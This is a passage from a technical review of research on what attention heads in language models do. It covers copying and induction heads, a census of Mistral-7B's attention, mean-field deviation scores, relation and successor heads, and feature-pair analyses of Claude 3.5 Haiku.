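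Godey and Artzi tested 1.7-billion-parameter models on 64 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The copy-paste models had 4 induction heads (heads with an induction score above 0.3), compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The copy-paste models still copied better, and those with access to the whole text predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested. With 1,024 tokens before the repeat, an ordinary model's loss on the repeated half was 13.8 nats, worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

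After the same amount of training, the models' average accuracy on standard benchmarks was also 0.4 to 0.9 points higher. The largest gains, of 2.5 to 4.0 points, came on a test in which the missing word has often appeared earlier in the passage. But the models also became better at predicting tokens they didn't copy.

Godey and Artzi attribute this to how the training signal reaches the rest of the model. The signal has one value for every token in the vocabulary, and the usual output layer compresses it into a much smaller vector. In their measurements, this layer loses over 99% of the signal's size, while the copying component, which handles only the tokens in the text, can preserve up to 85% of it. When they stopped the component's signal from reaching the earlier layers, most of the benefit disappeared.

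They also trained small models on sequences that repeat a single symbol. With 512,000 possible symbols, an ordinary model reached 34% accuracy, while the copy-paste model solved the task at every vocabulary size. This fits the clamping study, in which more labels made the copying part harder to learn. An induction head has to find the right token and then get it through the output layer, and the second step can account for much of the difficulty.

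The added component does much of the copying that induction heads do in ordinary models, so the experiment shows that the number of induction heads depends partly on what else in the model can copy. The experiment doesn't show that a model can copy without attention, because the added component is itself a form of attention that compares a query with keys from earlier positions.

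## How much of attention's work is copying

Researchers found most of the heads described so far by looking for one behavior, which can't show how common that behavior is. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Mark Oskin, University of Washington, November 2026) instead surveys where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend as the model reads ordinary prose. The data came from 102,400 positions in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels.

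### A census of one model

The census sorts each head's attention by the relation between the attended token and the current one. For example, when the current token is "Ms" and "Ms Okafor" appeared earlier, attention to "Okafor" counts as induction and attention to the earlier "Ms" counts as copying. About 60% of all attention fell on sinks, the default positions that heads attend to when there is no match. The table breaks down the rest.

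| Kind | Attended token | Share of attention outside sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby | The current token itself | 7.2% |
| | The previous token | 8.1% |
| | 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| | 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| | 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Distant | Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| | Function tokens, such as articles and commas, 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Induction | The token after the last occurrence of the current one | 1.7% |
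| | The same, but matching vectors from the middle layers instead of tokens | 1.7% |
| Copying | An earlier occurrence of the current token | 1.5% |
| | The token before that occurrence | 1.0% |
| Structure | Numbers and formatting | 3.2% |
| | The start of a sentence or paragraph | 2.5% |
| | The matching quotation mark or bracket | 0.1% |

Just over half of this attention stays within 64 tokens. Induction, copying and structure together account for about 12%, and induction and copying alone account for about 6%.

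The 6% measures attention to places that a repeat of the current token picks out. It doesn't estimate how much attention copies in the broader sense of claim (a), that many heads copy what they attend to, because the categories describe where heads attend, not what they write. A name mover that copies a distant name would mostly count under distant content, and a previous-token head copies a token into the next position but counts as nearby. The 6% would probably be higher for code or lists, which contain more repetition than novels.

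Hardly any heads specialize in one category. For the median head, the largest category holds 23% of its attention outside sinks. Distant content is the largest category for 490 heads, the previous token for 214, the band from 17 to 64 tokens back for 208, and the current token for 69. The remaining categories, including induction, are the largest for a combined 43 heads.

### Where attention rests

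Oskin defined sinks as the start-of-text token, the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any token that drew more than 5% of a passage's attention. In layer 2, sinks received 84% of all attention, and the residual stream vector at the start token was 614 times as long as the median vector. A quarter of the heads put at least 90% of their attention on sinks at more than 22.6% of positions.

To test whether this attention has any effect, Oskin took the share that a head gave to sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the two layers tested, this harmed prediction more than removing the head. The sink therefore seems to keep the head from adding noise.

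Some of the attention that the census sets aside is still useful, however. The "fuzzy" induction head that responds to rhyme attends to line breaks, so the census would count its attention as resting on a sink. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) also describes three early heads in GPT-2 Small that attend mainly to the start token but still write something useful. The amount of attention they give it varies smoothly with the current position, so the size of their output encodes that position.

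### Why a small share can decide a prediction

Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a comma and 10% to "Okafor". Through its OV circuit, full attention to the comma would raise one logit by 0.1, while full attention to "Okafor" would raise the "Okafor" logit by 20. The head therefore adds 0.09 to the first logit and 2.0 to the second. Adding 2.0 multiplies the odds of "Okafor" by about 7.4, so 10% of the attention produces nearly all of the head's effect.

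Averages also hide heads that matter only occasionally. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the right name at one position in fifty and attends only to a sink token everywhere else, names get just 1.8% of its attention on average.

Oskin therefore tested how well each kind of attention predicts the next token. For each of the largest categories, Oskin turned the 16 heads with the most attention of that kind into a copying rule, added the rule to a simple predictor based on word counts, and measured how much more often the combined predictor agreed with Mistral's top prediction. Attention to the current token, the previous token or tokens 9 to 16 positions back raised agreement by at most 0.08 percentage points.

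Distant content added about 1.6 points. The rule for these heads was to go to the earlier occurrence of the current token they attend to and copy what came next, which means much of the useful distant reading is also a form of copying. Always choosing the latest occurrence added only 0.59 to 0.74 points, and the best method that chose an occurrence from the text alone added 0.96. The heads do better because they choose a more useful occurrence. In one example, they help complete "said the" with "sergeant", from "said my convict to the sergeant" hundreds of tokens earlier.

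The test measures only direct forecasts, so it misses what previous-token heads contribute through induction heads.

The census also supports D'Angelo and colleagues' account of induction heads as a weighted vote, which they derived from small models. Across all heads, a token that follows a one-token match gets 1.71 times the usual attention for its distance. After a two-token match it gets 3.80 times as much, and after a longer match 4.6 times. In one head in layer 18, the figure is 20.7 after a one-token match and 176.3 after a two-token match.

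### Predicting a head from its averages

Another way to survey a whole model is to work out what each head would do if it responded only to which words are present, and then see which heads do something else. Adler and colleagues call the prediction a mean field, a term from physics for replacing many individual interactions with their average. They use two averages, measured on about two million tokens of text. $W_{st}$ is the attention that a head pays from token $s$ to token $t$, averaged over texts that contain both. $\mu_t$ is the average vector that the head's OV circuit produces from $t$. If each token occurs only once in a text, the predicted output is

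$$\hat{z} = \sum_{t} \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'} W_{st'}}\; \mu_t$$

where both sums run over the tokens in that text. Suppose a head's average attention from "Ms" is 0.06 to "Okafor" and 0.02 to "Patel". In a text with both names, and ignoring all other tokens, the prediction gives "Okafor" a weight of 0.75 and "Patel" 0.25. The order of the words makes no difference. An induction head departs from this prediction because its attention depends on which name followed "Ms".

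To rank the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, Adler and colleagues averaged each head's real and predicted outputs over all texts with the same current token. They then measured the angle between the two averages. A deviation of 0 means the averages point in the same direction.

| Heads in GPT-2 Small | Deviation |
|---|---|
| Five positional heads | 0.34–0.41 |
| Four "content movers" | 0.26–0.34 |
| Three induction heads | 0.25–0.29 |
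| Five name movers and backup name movers | 0.25–0.26 |
| Three previous-token heads | 0.09–0.10 |
| Three duplicate-token heads | 0.00–0.08 |

The first four groups make up 17 of the 20 highest-ranking heads, and the other three heads have no clear role. The positional heads may exist only in models like GPT-2, which add position information to the residual stream at the start.

The content movers are the main new finding. Adler and colleagues looked at the eight places where one of these heads, L9H8, departed most from its prediction, and translated the difference into tokens. In all eight, the tokens were related to the document's topic. After "the U.K.", for example, they included "Britain" and "London". The other three content movers seem to respond to sentence patterns, such as lists or "as quickly as I could". These interpretations are each based on a few examples, and Adler and colleagues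 don't consider them complete.

A topic isn't a token in the text, so moving it isn't literally copying. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, found a similar case in Qwen3.6-27B. The model had to recognize the language of a passage and look up a matching symbol in a table. Mazaheri replaced activations at the final position with ones from a passage in another language, then measured how strongly the new language showed up there. At layer 39, replacing only the attention output had 85% of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream vector. Replacing any of the MLP outputs tested in that part of the model didn't make the new language show up more strongly. Mazaheri didn't trace where in the passage the information came from.

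Previous-token heads have low deviation scores even though the mean field predicts them badly in a single text, where each head attends to one position while the prediction spreads attention over many. Over thousands of texts, a head's average output reflects which tokens usually come before the current one, and the errors cancel. A low deviation therefore means that a head applies the same rule everywhere, not that its output is independent of the text or that it does little.

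Adler and colleagues suggest that looking something up in a text takes both kinds of head. One kind applies the same rule at every position, such as recording the previous token, before it is clear which record will be needed. The other kind then reads the record that is relevant in the given text. In the induction circuit, the previous-token heads score near the bottom and the induction heads near the top.

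The ranking still understates induction heads, because exact repeats are rare in ordinary text. When the researchers gave GPT-2 a passage followed by an exact copy, the deviations of four heads, measured one position at a time, rose by 0.48 to 0.64.

Adler and colleagues also replaced every head in three Pythia models with its mean-field prediction, wherever the current token was one of the 1,000 most common. Until about step 100 of training, the replacement didn't change the loss, which had already fallen by more than 3 nats, so none of that early learning required information about word order. The loss added by the replacement then rose sharply as induction heads formed. After 100 billion training tokens, it was about 2.5 to 2.8 nats in two of these models and in OLMo-2-7B. That increase also reflects grammar, every other use of context, and any disruption from the replacement itself, so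 it can't be attributed to induction alone.

### Reading functions from the weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, surveyed what heads write, which neither attention shares nor averages show directly. They started from the same OV tables that Elhage and colleagues used for one-layer models. For most models, they first passed the token embeddings through the first MLP layer. They then tested each table on lists of word pairs, such as countries and their capitals. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second word is among the logits that the first word raises most:

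$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\,t \in \text{top-}k(s)\,\right]$$

Here $D_R$ is the list of pairs, and the bracket is 1 if $t$ is among the top $k$ tokens for $s$ and 0 otherwise. A head counts as performing a relation if it scores at least 15%. The table gives the number of such heads for some of the 20 relations.

| Relation | GPT-2 XL (1,200 heads) | Pythia 6.9B (1,024) | Llama-3.1 70B (5,120) |
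|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 35 | 11 | 1 |
| Copy a name | 71 | 27 | 14 |
| Country to capital | 60 | 26 | 26 |
| Adjective to comparative ("big" to "bigger") | 45 | 27 | 25 |
| Verb to past tense | 15 | 17 | 18 |
| Word to first letter | 4 | 13 | 19 |

By this measure, fewer than 3% of heads in any of these models copy words in general, compared with 10 of 12 in the one-layer model. Much of the gap arises because this test is stricter. The eigenvalue score requires only that tokens raise their own logits on average, while here the copied word must rank first, or among the top three in Llama. Llama's larger vocabulary also contains more variants of each word, which can push the exact copy down the ranking. Even Llama's best copying head passed for only 22% of the words. The test can also miss copying heads, especially in early layers, because other parts of the model must process their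 output before it resembles a token.

The labels predict the effect of removing heads. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads with the highest scores for capitals reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads left it at 95%. Removing the top word-copying heads reduced accuracy on copying only from 100% to 68%, presumably because heads below the cutoff can also copy. For at least one relation, between 20% and 36% of the heads with a known relation lowered the logit of the related word instead of raising it, much as copy suppression does.

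A fixed list of relations can't reveal unexpected functions, so for each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, Elhelo and Geva listed the 30 tokens that its OV circuit amplifies most and, for each of these, the five tokens it raises most. They then asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern in the list, and it described one for 62% of heads. In a sample of 107 of these heads, 38% of the patterns concerned meaning, such as going from "day" to "month", 36% were simple operations such as capitalizing a word, and 26% were linguistic, such as completing "inhib" as "inhibition". GPT-4o agreed with human judgment on whether there was a pattern 80% of the time.

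### Heads that change what they move

Many of these relations are transformations, which complicates claim (c), that attention mainly moves information while MLP layers transform it. The best-studied example is a head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

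They tested numbers, months, days, letters and other sequences. A head passes for "Monday" if attending to that token raises the score of "Tuesday" more than that of any other day, and it counts as a successor head if it passes for over half of the tokens. This test is looser than Elhelo and Geva's because it compares "Tuesday" only with the other days, not with the whole vocabulary.

The first MLP layer contributes by giving tokens with the same place in different sequences, such as "2", "second" and "February", a shared numerical component. Gould and colleagues broke this layer's output into features, directions in the vector that stand for recognizable properties. Ten of these features corresponded to the last digit of a number. When the researchers passed the feature for 5 through the head's OV circuit, it raised the scores of tokens ending in 6. The step from one number to the next therefore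 takes place in the attention head's own weights.

They could also edit the number. When they removed the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head favored "eighth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. The edits worked much less often when the new digit was lower, because the head tends to favor larger numbers, and they failed for days and letters. The ten features are therefore only part of what the head uses.

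In ordinary text, the successor head in Pythia-1.4B does more than succession. Gould and colleagues looked for places in 128 passages where the head improved the model's prediction. Succession accounted for about 38% of the total improvement. Some of the rest came from predicting acronyms, such as "MR" as the start of the acronym after "Medical Research Council Technology", and a little came from copying. About 29% fit none of the researchers' categories.

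### Whether the head is the right unit

A head that does several unrelated jobs is hard to count by function. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One early head attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from a line break to the previous one. The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviors, so the same weights seem to perform three distinct functions.

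Earlier research at Anthropic had already tried a smaller unit. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention through pairs of features. They use a separately trained network to write the residual stream vector at each position as a sum of features. If the current position has features $u_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and an earlier position has features $v_j$ with strengths $b_j$, the attention score is

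$$\Big(\sum_i a_i u_i\Big)^{T} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j b_j v_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \left(u_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j\right)$$

plus terms for what the features leave out. Each term on the right is one pair's contribution to the score, so researchers can list the pairs that contribute most.

They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku on a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". In the textbook circuit, a head would match the second "Aunt" with a record of the first. The heads that moved "Sally" instead responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

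The earlier step also differed from the textbook account. The heads that moved "Aunt" to the position of "Sally" did so mainly because a feature for first names matched one for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". But Kamath and colleagues left position out of their analysis, and it probably also matters here.

When the text contained "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with "Aunt Mary", both kinds of matching appeared together. A feature for "Mary" matched one for the token after "Mary", as in ordinary induction, and features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The two pairs contributed independently to the same attention scores. When the researchers removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys at "Sally", in the heads that mattered most, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

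They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change less than half as many, so the other heads had been compensating. Even a simple case of induction in this model therefore depends on many heads, none of which needs to be an induction head on other texts.

The same method helps explain antonyms, which concept heads alone could not. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (large). Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of attention heads connected features for "small" to features for "large". When they weakened a feature for opposites in these heads' queries, the model began to predict "petit" and its synonyms. So some attention heads seem to turn a meaning into its opposite as they move it.

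Other heads do copy literally once they have selected a source. Luger and colleagues found that the rhyming head selects a line break through a "fuzzy" match based on sound, but its OV circuit then only raises the logit of a line break.

Feature pairs explain the score of one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, and researchers still have to look for important competition between positions by hand. The right unit of analysis may also be smaller or larger than a head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which a single head compares queries and keys into parts that people can interpret. Transformer Circuits Thread instead describes a model component that assigns each feature a weighted combination of several heads' attention patterns.
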